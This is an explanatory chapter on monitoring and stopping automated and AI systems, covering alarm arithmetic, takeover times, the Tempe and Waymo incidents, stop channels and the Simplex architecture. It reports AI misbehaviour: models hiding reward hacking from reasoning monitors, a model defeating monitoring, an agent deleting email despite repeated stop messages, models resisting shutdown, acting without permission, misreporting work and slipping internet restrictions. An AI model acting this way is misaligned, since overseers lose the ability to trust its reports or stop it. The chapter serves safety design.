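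Often nobody knows how much harm false alarms and misses would do, or trusts the probabilities. *SAFE* instead sets its threshold from successful runs, using a version of the conformal prediction method used to decide when robots should ask for help. The designer chooses a limit, such as false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs, and the method guarantees that the false alarm rate stays within it on average if new runs resemble the old ones. The guarantee doesn't cover misses, so even a detector that never raised an alarm would meet it.

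### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one loan decision in 1,000 is a malfunction. A monitor detects 95% of malfunctions and raises a false alarm on 2% of sound decisions, which sounds excellent. Over 100,000 decisions:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound decisions | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 1 in 22, are real. False alarms outnumber real ones because the system makes far more sound decisions than faulty ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

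By the same arithmetic, the share of a robot detector's alarms that are false can rise as the robot improves. With one run in five failing, about four in five of ReAP's alarms in the table would be real. If a better robot failed once in 1,000 runs and the detector's rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 60 would be real.

The monitor is still useful despite this high false alarm rate, because checking 22 loans costs $1,100 and prevents one loss of $5,000. But the calculation assumes that the officer checks the twenty-second loan as carefully as the first, and people become less attentive as they repeat a check. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that Anthropic produced new training environments for its models faster than it could check them. Alerts that needed human review piled up, and some reviewers dismissed warnings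 of real problems as false positives. The company froze changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

Designers can reduce false alarms by running a slower, more careful test on whatever the first test flags, as Claude Code's two-stage classifier does. If the bank added a second test with the same error rates, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, about 90 of the 95 real alarms would remain but only 40 of the 1,998 false ones. More than two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be real. However, misses would also double, from five to about ten.

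Counting alarms also helps when a fault affects many decisions at once. On a normal day with 1,000 decisions, the bank's monitor would raise about 21 alarms. If a frozen feed corrupted 100 of those decisions, the monitor would raise about 113. No single alarm would be convincing evidence of a fault, but the total would be clearly abnormal.

### Monitors that miss the same faults

A bank worried about missing malfunctions might install two monitors and act when either raises an alarm. If each monitor misses 10% of malfunctions, both will miss the same malfunction 1% of the time (10% of 10%) only if their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other.

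Suppose instead that 8% of malfunctions come from a frozen credit feed, and that both monitors rely on that feed and so miss all of these. Each also misses about 2% of malfunctions for unrelated reasons, which brings its total to 10%. Together they miss slightly more than 8%, so the second monitor adds very little, and it would add nothing if the two had exactly the same weaknesses.

On one set of simulated tasks reported by Liu and colleagues, each of ReAP's two monitors missed about 14% or 15% of failures. If their errors had been independent, the pair would have missed about 2%. The published averages imply that it missed about 14%, while false alarms rose from about 27% of successful runs to 29%. The pair did raise its alarms somewhat earlier, and on the other three sets of tasks it caught more failures than either monitor alone, though far fewer than it would have if the errors had been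 independent.

ReAP's design probably explains much of this. The predicting monitor works in the representation that the other monitor learned and passes its prediction through the same final scoring stage. Both monitors can therefore miss a failure that leaves no trace in that representation.

Monitors are less likely to miss the same malfunctions if they use different evidence. The bank's checks on credit history dates and on repayments have little in common, whereas two neural networks that process the same applications may miss mostly the same malfunctions. Different designs don't guarantee that monitors fail independently, but the bank could test this by running both monitors on the same known malfunctions and counting how many they both miss.

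### Training the warning away

If developers train a system until a monitor stops flagging bad behaviour, the system may stop misbehaving, or it may keep misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't flag. The training rewards both outcomes equally because both reduce the number of flags.

A language model's written reasoning provides the clearest evidence that it has malfunctioned. Models in training sometimes exploit flaws in how a task is graded to earn a high score, for example by subverting the tests meant to check their code. Engineers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often state such plans in their reasoning, with phrases like "Let's hack", so a second language model can spot them. When OpenAI penalised these thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent.

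Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a similar result at Google. During one training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the accompanying safety report. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

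If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that read only the reasoning would therefore have shown a slight drop in hacking when hacking had increased. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave hacks unmentioned.

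Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to thezvi. This is sensible but may not be enough, because indirect pressure could have some of the same effect. thezvi also reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

This problem can also affect models other than language models. If the bank retrained its loan model until the simple corrective model stopped raising alarms, the loan model could learn to copy the simple one, including its mistakes about surgeons. The bank would then have lost both an accurate model and a useful monitor. It can still use alarms to find faults and repair their causes, such as a broken data feed or bad training data. To find out whether a repair worked, it needs at least one check that was not used in training.

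## Handing control to a person in time

An alarm prevents harm only if someone or something acts on it soon enough. If designers rely on a person to act, control has to pass to that person while they can still use it. ISO/IEC call this a transfer of control, in which control points, such as a steering wheel or a pause button, pass from one controller to another. The transfer does not by itself change what the system does. A driver who takes the wheel, for example, still has to steer or brake to avoid a collision.

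### The steps of a transfer

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver watches a film, and roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings that the software needs. The car sounds a chime and vibrates the seat. The driver has to notice, look up, and work out whether to brake, change lanes or follow the cones. She then takes the wheel and puts her foot on the pedal, a step ISO/IEC call engagement of control. A dashboard message confirms that she is driving, and she steers through the roadworks. Once the markings return, she presses a button to give the control points back, which is called disengagement.

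These steps can happen out of order. A driver's hands may reach the wheel before she understands the problem. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites experiments in which drivers took about the same time across situations to get their hands and feet into position, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A car that treats hands on the wheel as proof of readiness may therefore hand over control too early.

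ISO/IEC warn that uncertainty can arise on both sides during a transfer. The software may not be able to tell whether a driver is taking over or steadying herself, and the driver may not know whether the car will still brake by itself after she turns the wheel. If each side leaves the braking to the other, the car won't brake. The remedy is to confirm the transfer, which ISO/IEC allow as part of engagement. Pilots do this aloud, with one saying "I have control" and the other answering "you have control". A car could keep driving until the driver makes a deliberate input, then show which functions it has stopped performing.

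During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a US Army crew operating Patriot air-defence missiles unintentionally gave control to a computer. According to Breaking Defense, two of the 11 Patriot launches shot down allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired unless a person overrode it. Much of its software came from an older system for intercepting nuclear missiles high in the atmosphere, where almost every object on the radar would be hostile. Neither the commanders nor the operators understood how strongly this biased the software towards firing.

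The army then put the launchers on standby but left the computer in automatic mode so that it could keep tracking threats. When a sensor glitch falsely showed an incoming missile, an officer ordered the crew to "bring your launchers to ready", meaning that they should prepare to fire. But readying the launchers reconnected them to a computer that was still set to fire, and it launched a missile that killed the pilot of a US Navy F-18. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

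### The time condition

A person can prevent harm only if:

detection time + alerting time + orientation time + action time < time the hazard allows

Orientation covers everything from noticing the alert to understanding what to do. The time the hazard allows starts when the system could first detect the hazard and ends at the last moment when an action would still prevent the harm.

Suppose the software takes 0.5 seconds to detect an obstacle and 0.5 seconds to alert the driver, who takes 4 seconds to orient herself and 1 second to press the brake. In those 6 seconds, a car moving at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour) travels 180 metres.

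The car starts to brake only at the end of those 180 metres. If it slows at 6 metres per second squared, it needs another 75 metres to stop, so the software has to detect a stationary obstacle at least 255 metres away. If the sensors reach only 200 metres, this driver can't stop in time. Halving the orientation time would save 60 metres, compared with 7.5 metres for halving the detection time.

The same condition applies to slower systems. Suppose a bank's automatic loans pay out after an hour and the credit feed freezes. A monitor takes 10 minutes to detect the fault and 5 to reach a loan officer. She needs 30 minutes to work out what is wrong and 5 to block the payments, so she finishes with 10 minutes to spare. If she is at lunch when the alert arrives, the first bad loans will probably pay out before she understands the problem.

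### How long drivers take

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers in a simulator took to resume control when there was no emergency. According to Claims Journal (2017), 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove at 70 miles per hour, with and without a second task, and were asked to take over at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres during the fastest response and about 800 during the slowest. Drivers with a second task took longer, and their times varied more.

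*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the most comprehensive comparison of take-over times. It combined 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators.

| Evidence | What it covers | Time to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Eriksson and Stanton | 26 drivers in a simulator, no emergency | 1.9 to 25.7 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues | 520 average times from 129 studies | Averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 |
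| Manufacturers' data cited by Liang and colleagues | 1,143 takeovers in real cars | Averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer, 1.14 overall |

Times were much shorter in the real cars than in the simulators. One possible reason is that people testing a prototype are already watching the road, unlike people watching a film.

Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They were slower when they had been holding a device or doing a task that took their eyes off the road. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

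Some of the longest takeover times probably show how long drivers chose to take. In the study with an average of almost 20 seconds, the car gave a 60-second countdown, so drivers had little reason to hurry. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found the same pattern over shorter periods. Drivers took over after an average of 1.14 seconds when the car gave them 3 seconds, and after 3.04 seconds when it gave them 7. A slow response in a relaxed test therefore doesn't prove that the driver would be slow in an emergency.

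A fast response also does not prove that the driver is in control. Liang and colleagues treat the driver's first conscious input as the start of a takeover. Researchers commonly identify this input as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. A driver can do either before checking the next lane.

Designers still have to choose a time budget, the time the car gives the driver before it stops driving. According to one earlier review, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds is adequate. Designers shouldn't base the budget on an average because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds, so even a 6-second budget would probably have been too short for some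 of them. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) therefore advises designers to consider the whole range of times.

### Why watching is hard

Experiments with takeover requests assume that the system can detect when it has reached its limits. If it can't, the person has to notice the problem unprompted. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this is a bad job to give a person. It discusses chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, where designers automated what they could and left operators to monitor the machinery and take over when it failed.

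Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments that found that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concludes that automatic alarms have to monitor for rare faults, but then somebody has to notice if the alarms stop working. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

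An operator who isn't controlling the process also loses track of its state. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't get that time. The system may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller might keep opening a valve to make up for a leak, so the pressure looks normal until the valve can't open any further. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems fail obviously.

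Finally, operators lose skills they don't use. After years of watching a screen, an experienced operator may perform like a novice, repeatedly overshooting the target instead of moving the process smoothly to a new level. She also takes over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned by running the plants manually, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

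The crew of Air France Flight 447 faced several of these problems at once in 2009. As Breaking Defense recounts, the airspeed indicators froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot disengaged. The surprised pilots couldn't work out what had happened, and one of them kept pulling back on the stick. The normal flight mode would have kept this from becoming dangerous, but the plane was now in a mode the crew had experienced only in simulators. It stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

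Some evidence suggests that using AI can weaken people's skills within months. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in only 22.4% of the examinations they did without the software. The two periods involved different patients, so something other than the software might explain part of the drop. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out. In either case, a hospital may not be able to rely on them to perform as well as before when the software fails.

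### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

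| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", losing the record of her movement at each change | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
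| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to prevent the crash. Nineteen minutes earlier, the software had warned the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had responded at that speed again, an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would also have been too late.

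Uber relied on the operator to see the hazard herself. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and prevent the crash. Uber's operator had been streaming a video on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. But it also found that people are consistently very bad at monitoring automation, and that they notice failures less often when failures are rare. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it seldom checked the videos. Uber therefore had good reason to expect that some operators would not be watching the road.

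The company had also removed other protections. It switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because Volvo's radar and its own might interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, it reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It also suppressed its own software's braking for a second because it worried about false alarms. Each decision had a practical reason, but together they left one person as almost the only defence.

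When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's braking system on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time, without needing to hand control to a person.

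### One person supervising many systems

Companies often want one person to supervise many systems. The number one person can handle is called the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a system works acceptably without attention, and on the interaction time, which is how long she then has to spend on it:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose each warehouse robot runs for 20 minutes before it needs a minute of help. While one robot runs, the supervisor can help 20 others, so she can handle 21 in all.

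Suppose a spilled load blocks the main aisle, and every robot needs help after 2 minutes. The fan-out falls to 3, so most of the 21 robots stand still. If the confusion also doubles the time the supervisor needs for each robot, the fan-out falls to 2. A company that staffed the warehouse for an ordinary day would have far too few people, even though the robots and the supervisor are as capable as before.

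Even on an ordinary day, 21 is an upper limit. The supervisor could manage that many only if she worked without a pause and the robots needed help at perfectly regular intervals. If two need help at once, one has to wait. The interaction time must also include the time she needs to understand each robot's situation, which is easy to leave out.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 driverless taxis, or one for every 43. If each request took a minute, an agent could serve 43 cars only if each car ran for 42 minutes between requests. The real requirement is lower because not every car is on the road at once. The agents respond to requests from the software, which can reject their advice. Because they do not watch the cars continuously, they largely avoid the vigilance problem, but they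 have to understand each scene from scratch.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether these numbers are adequate. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, answered Senator Ed Markey's questions about remote assistance, but that none disclosed how often their staff intervene.

### The San Francisco power cut

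On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

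By Baum and Laux's definition, the agent was in the loop for each confirmation, because the car did not move until somebody answered. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and agents took longer to respond. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and the rest required someone to retrieve the car. Waymo notes that the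 count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic problems as well as those at dark traffic lights.

The average workload doesn't explain the backlog. If the cars made all 7,000 crossings in the six hours before the suspension, they averaged about 20 a minute. Twenty agents could have confirmed every crossing if each confirmation took a minute and the requests were evenly spaced. The requests must have come in bunches or taken much longer than a minute, or most of the agents must have been busy with other cars. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed.

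The delays also affected emergency services. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo apologised, but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it has relative to the size of its fleet.

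Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Waymo can also mark a whole region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. This seems better than just hiring more agents, because hundreds of cars were sending much the same request and one decision can resolve most of them. However, a mistake in that decision would affect every car in the region.

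### Designing a better handover

Warning the driver earlier is the most direct way to meet the time condition. A car that has a map of the roadworks can alert its driver a minute ahead, long before its cameras detect the missing lane markings. But Liang and colleagues find that longer time budgets help only up to a point. If the warning comes so early that nothing seems wrong, the driver may dismiss it as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long this driver will need and add a margin. The car could allow more time if she has been reading, for example. This is promising but relies on a good prediction, and the slowest drivers are likely to be the hardest to predict.

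The display should show who has control, which mode the system is in and what it will do next. The Patriot crew needed to know that the computer would fire as soon as the launchers were ready. A driver needs to know whether the car will keep braking after she takes the wheel. Igor Cherepinsky, who led work on automated helicopters at Sikorsky, described to Breaking Defense a system that monitors the pilot throughout the flight and returns only the tasks the pilot is ready to take on. Such a system would have suited the Air France crew better than an autopilot that disengaged, if the computer could have kept flying safely without the airspeed readings.

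People who may have to take over also need practice. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. A hospital could likewise have doctors do some examinations without AI. The finding that drivers respond faster after an earlier takeover supports this, though it shows only a short-term benefit. Operators can't rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommends teaching them general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses. She points out that the most reliable systems may require the most training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

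Companies have to plan their staffing for requests that arrive together. A company can estimate how many systems a single event, such as a power cut, software update or network failure, might affect and how long each system can safely wait. It can then keep trained people on call, reduce the size of the fleet when requests rise or combine similar requests into one decision. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged. A rule to send no more cars into the area once waiting times passed an agreed limit might have prevented many of the later stops.

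None of these measures helps if the hazard allows less time than any person needs to respond. Bainbridge concludes that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The response also has to suit the place where the failure happens. Waymo's cars could already wait without a person's help, but a car waiting at a junction can block an ambulance.

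## Overriding, stopping and falling back to a safe state

Someone who has gained control of a faulty system can do anything from correcting one output to cutting the power. Milder interventions keep more of the system working, but the person needs a better idea of what has gone wrong. A loan officer who knows which application the model misjudged can correct that one decision. If she knows only that approvals have jumped, she may have to stop the model before she can find out why.

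### Six interventions, from mild to drastic

| Intervention | At the loan desk | What keeps working | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one output | The officer turns an approval into a refusal | Everything else | The next application may get the same error |
| Forbid a class of actions | No automatic loans above $10,000 | All smaller loans | Misses faults in the smaller loans |
| Reduce permissions | The model can recommend loans but can't pay them out | Scoring | Staff have to make every payment |
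| Pause | The model takes no new applications but keeps its queue | Nothing new | Applicants wait, and the fault remains |
| Switch to a fallback | Staff use a printed scorecard | Lending, more slowly | Less accurate decisions, and fewer of them |
| Shut down | The bank switches off the model | Nothing | Unfinished work may be lost |

Removing a system's permission to take an action is more reliable than forbidding the action, because a rule works only if the forbidden action is recognised each time, whereas a system without the permission can't carry it out in any form. Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose OpenClaw agent began deleting her email, had asked it only to suggest what to delete. The agent needed to read her messages for that, but Gmail lets users grant a program permission to read without permission to delete. With that setting, the agent couldn't have damaged the inbox even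 if it lost her instructions.

A pause must not leave certain operations half finished. If the loan model stops after the money has left the bank but before the loan is on record, the customer has $9,000 and no repayment schedule. ISO/IEC use the term "atomic operation" for one that a system performs either completely or not at all. Paying out a loan and recording it should be a single atomic operation, with pauses allowed only before or after it. The system then can't stop instantly, so designers have to add the duration of the longest atomic operation to the stopping time.

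The controller also has to check that the intervention worked. According to ISO/IEC, a system can fail to reach the intended state, in which case it may return to its original state or try again. For example, when an officer pauses payments, the pause button turning grey shows only that somebody pressed it. Seeing that no payments have left for five minutes is better evidence that the pause worked.

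When the fault is unclear and waiting does little harm, it makes sense to pause first and choose a narrower intervention later. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this during limited internal use of a model that could work on a task for a long time, suspending access after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. In September 2026, the company also paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

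### Rules, fail-safes and non-AI alternatives

Kieseberg and colleagues propose several ways to regain control of an AI system, including an overriding rule that they call a "divine rule". A separate program checks each decision against the rule, blocks any that break it and raises a warning. The decision that scores best on the model's own measure may still be unacceptable, for ethical or other reasons. For example, a model that maximises a bank's profit might approve loans that borrowers can repay only by skipping meals.

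Kieseberg and colleagues also suggest building rules into the model, by changing the rewards it receives in training, by training it on outcomes to avoid or by biasing it so that certain results become impossible. These methods may prevent bad decisions, but they offer less control once the model is running. If the training didn't work, or further learning has weakened it, nothing outside the model blocks a bad decision. Kieseberg and colleagues question how stable such training is in models that continue to learn.

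A rule can act only on measured facts. Kieseberg and colleagues give the example of a rule that drops any decision that would harm a human. This rule works for a robot arm if a sensor detects a hand in its path. A loan program can't measure harm directly, so somebody has to choose a substitute, such as monthly repayments above 40% of income.

Designers have to decide what happens after a rule blocks an action. A bank can send a blocked loan to a loan officer, but a car keeps moving when its software blocks a steering command, so the rule has to provide a different command. Blocking an action can also cause harm. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had a rule that delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid braking for false alarms.

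An automatic fail-safe triggers when a particular event occurs inside the system. It might reset the model or shut everything down. Kieseberg and colleagues also call this a "logic bomb", a term that usually means malicious code that stays dormant until some condition sets it off. A fail-safe can act within milliseconds, before a person could react, but anyone who learns what triggers it can set it off on purpose. For example, if the loan desk closes after ten absurd applications in a row, a competitor could close it every morning by submitting ten of them.

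When an AI model is unavailable, operators can fall back on a non-AI alternative. A bank, for example, could use a scorecard that gives applicants points for income, savings and years in a job. The scorecard will be less accurate than the model, but staff can explain every result. The limit is usually capacity. If the model handles 1,000 applications a day and staff can score 200 by hand, the bank has to decide in advance which 200 to score first.

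### The stop messages in the OpenClaw case

Yue's agent had lost her instruction to wait for approval, and it carried on when she told it to stop. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked it what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to delete email until she reached the computer it was running on.

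Her own posts and screenshots are the main evidence for what happened. PC Gamer (2026) questioned whether the story was real, finding it odd that she never sent the word "stop" by itself. Accounts differ on how much email she lost. A screenshot suggests she lost less than the whole inbox, since one command was meant to delete messages from before 15 February that weren't on a keep list.

OpenClaw's software ends the agent's run when an incoming message consists only of a recognized stop phrase. According to a reply on X that PC Gamer quotes, the single word "stop" would have worked. Yue's longer messages apparently went to the model as ordinary conversation, so they did not end the run.

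The developers' next changes fit this explanation. A version released just after the incident added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the stop phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three phrases that Yue typed.

This is an improvement, but the message still has to match a listed phrase exactly. "Stop deleting my email" isn't on the list, and a frightened person could easily type it. By default, other messages sent during a run reach the model only at its next step, and the model then has to interpret them. An always-visible stop button would avoid the wording problem.

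Ending the agent's run may also leave other programs running. According to OpenClaw's instructions, the user should ask the agent to end any background processes it has started. If the agent has stopped responding sensibly, the user must still rely on it to do this or find the processes herself.

### Why a stop must work outside the AI's reasoning

A stop command that the model has to interpret may not stop the system, because the model must read the command, understand it and give it priority over the task. The fault that makes someone want to stop the system can disrupt any of these steps. Yue's agent had already lost one instruction to context compaction. A malicious web page might also tell an agent to disregard further messages from its user.

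Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. A less dramatic problem is that persistence makes an agent more useful but also harder to stop, since an agent trained to work around obstacles might treat a weak stop mechanism as another obstacle. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that OpenAI dropped the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. The model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. According to Mint, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that developers have to balance keeping a model within its authority against the risk of making it lazy when it meets an obstacle.

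An agent's report that it has stopped is poor evidence that it has. A program outside the agent should check that the process has ended and that no commands are still going out.

People can stop an agent at several points outside the model. The program that runs the agent can refuse to carry out its next command. The computer's operating system can end that program, as Yue eventually had it do. Someone can switch off the machine. An email provider can also cancel the agent's access, which works even if a copy of the agent is running on another computer. The later options depend less on the agent's own software, but they are less precise. Switching off a machine also stops everything else on it and may interrupt a payment halfway.

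Cancelling access matters more when there are many agents. Mint reports that hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents, working on a cybersecurity test, broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Finding and closing hundreds of agents one at a time would be slow, but if they all reach the internet through one gateway, an engineer can cut them all off by closing it. Mint adds that many of the publicly known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release, so shelving a release would not have prevented them.

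### Emergency backdoors and protected stop channels

Kieseberg and colleagues go further than a stop button and propose emergency backdoors, which are hidden or special ways to take over a system. The most extreme is a "destructive backdoor" that shuts an AI off completely. They have military systems in mind, and think such a backdoor could be especially necessary if the AI also strengthens its own defences. But an AI that searches for security weaknesses may well find the backdoor and close it.

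The security objection to giving operators a backdoor is that attackers can use it too. An enemy who discovers the backdoor in a battlefield system can switch the system off during a battle. Keeping it secret is weak protection, because engineers change jobs and attackers search software for such openings.

OpenClaw had a version of this problem. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026) reports that versions up to 2026.2.26 accepted stop phrases from people without authority over the agent, so a stranger who could message the agent could interrupt its work. The longer list of stop phrases that followed Yue's accident briefly gave strangers more ways to do this. The next release fixed the problem by checking the sender.

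The best answer to the objection is to replace the secret backdoor with a separately secured, authenticated stop channel. At the bank, the risk manager's stop command could travel over a network that the loan model can't reach. The command would carry a digital signature that only her key can produce, and a timestamp so that nobody could record an old command and resend it. A small program outside the model would check both before cutting the model's access to the payment system.

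Even an attacker who knows exactly how this channel works can't use it without the key. If the program accepts only the command "stop", a thief with the key can close the loan desk but can't approve loans, as they could through a backdoor that gave full control. The bank could also require two people to restart the model, so that one mistaken or dishonest person couldn't undo the stop.

An attacker might try to block the channel instead of using it. One defence is to have the control program send a signed signal every few seconds and let the model make payments only while the signals keep arriving. If someone cuts the channel, the payments stop. But an ordinary network fault also stops them, which is acceptable for a loan desk, though the same design would be unacceptable for a hospital ventilator.

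The information the controller sees needs the same protection. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security by trying to break in, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. An outsider with access to one could read the agent's passwords and change or filter what its owner saw. The owner might then never learn that she needed to stop the agent, even if her stop button was secure.

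A stop command can also require too much authentication. Anyone in a factory can press the emergency stop on a machine, and a worker whose sleeve is caught shouldn't have to enter a password. The building's locked doors already keep most strangers away from the button. Stronger checks make sense where people can send the command remotely or where a false stop could hurt someone.

### The Simplex architecture

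Someone still has to decide to use a stop channel. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, automates that decision. It combines a capable but not fully trusted controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified to work under stated conditions.

1. Engineers define what must never happen, such as a car hitting an obstacle.
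2. They build the simple controller and work out every state from which it can still prevent that outcome. For a car, this controller might only brake.
3. The capable controller, which could be an AI system, runs the car in normal conditions.
4. A switch checks the car's state many times a second and works out whether the simple controller could still keep it safe if the switch waited until the next check.
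5. If the answer is no, the switch gives control to the simple controller immediately.
6. The switch returns control only when the car is well within the safe range. Without that margin, control could pass back and forth several times a second.

The switch would respond to danger, whether or not the AI has made a mistake. It would let a badly malfunctioning model continue on an empty airfield, but take over from one that was working correctly and came too close to a wall. This avoids much of the difficulty of choosing alarm thresholds for faults that nobody can define.

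A car approaching a stationary obstacle shows how the switch works. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and the car then slows at 5 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is:

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 10 × 0.5 + 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 5 + 10 = 15 metres

The switch has to act while the car is at least 15 metres away, because at 14 metres the simple controller can no longer prevent a collision, however well it brakes.

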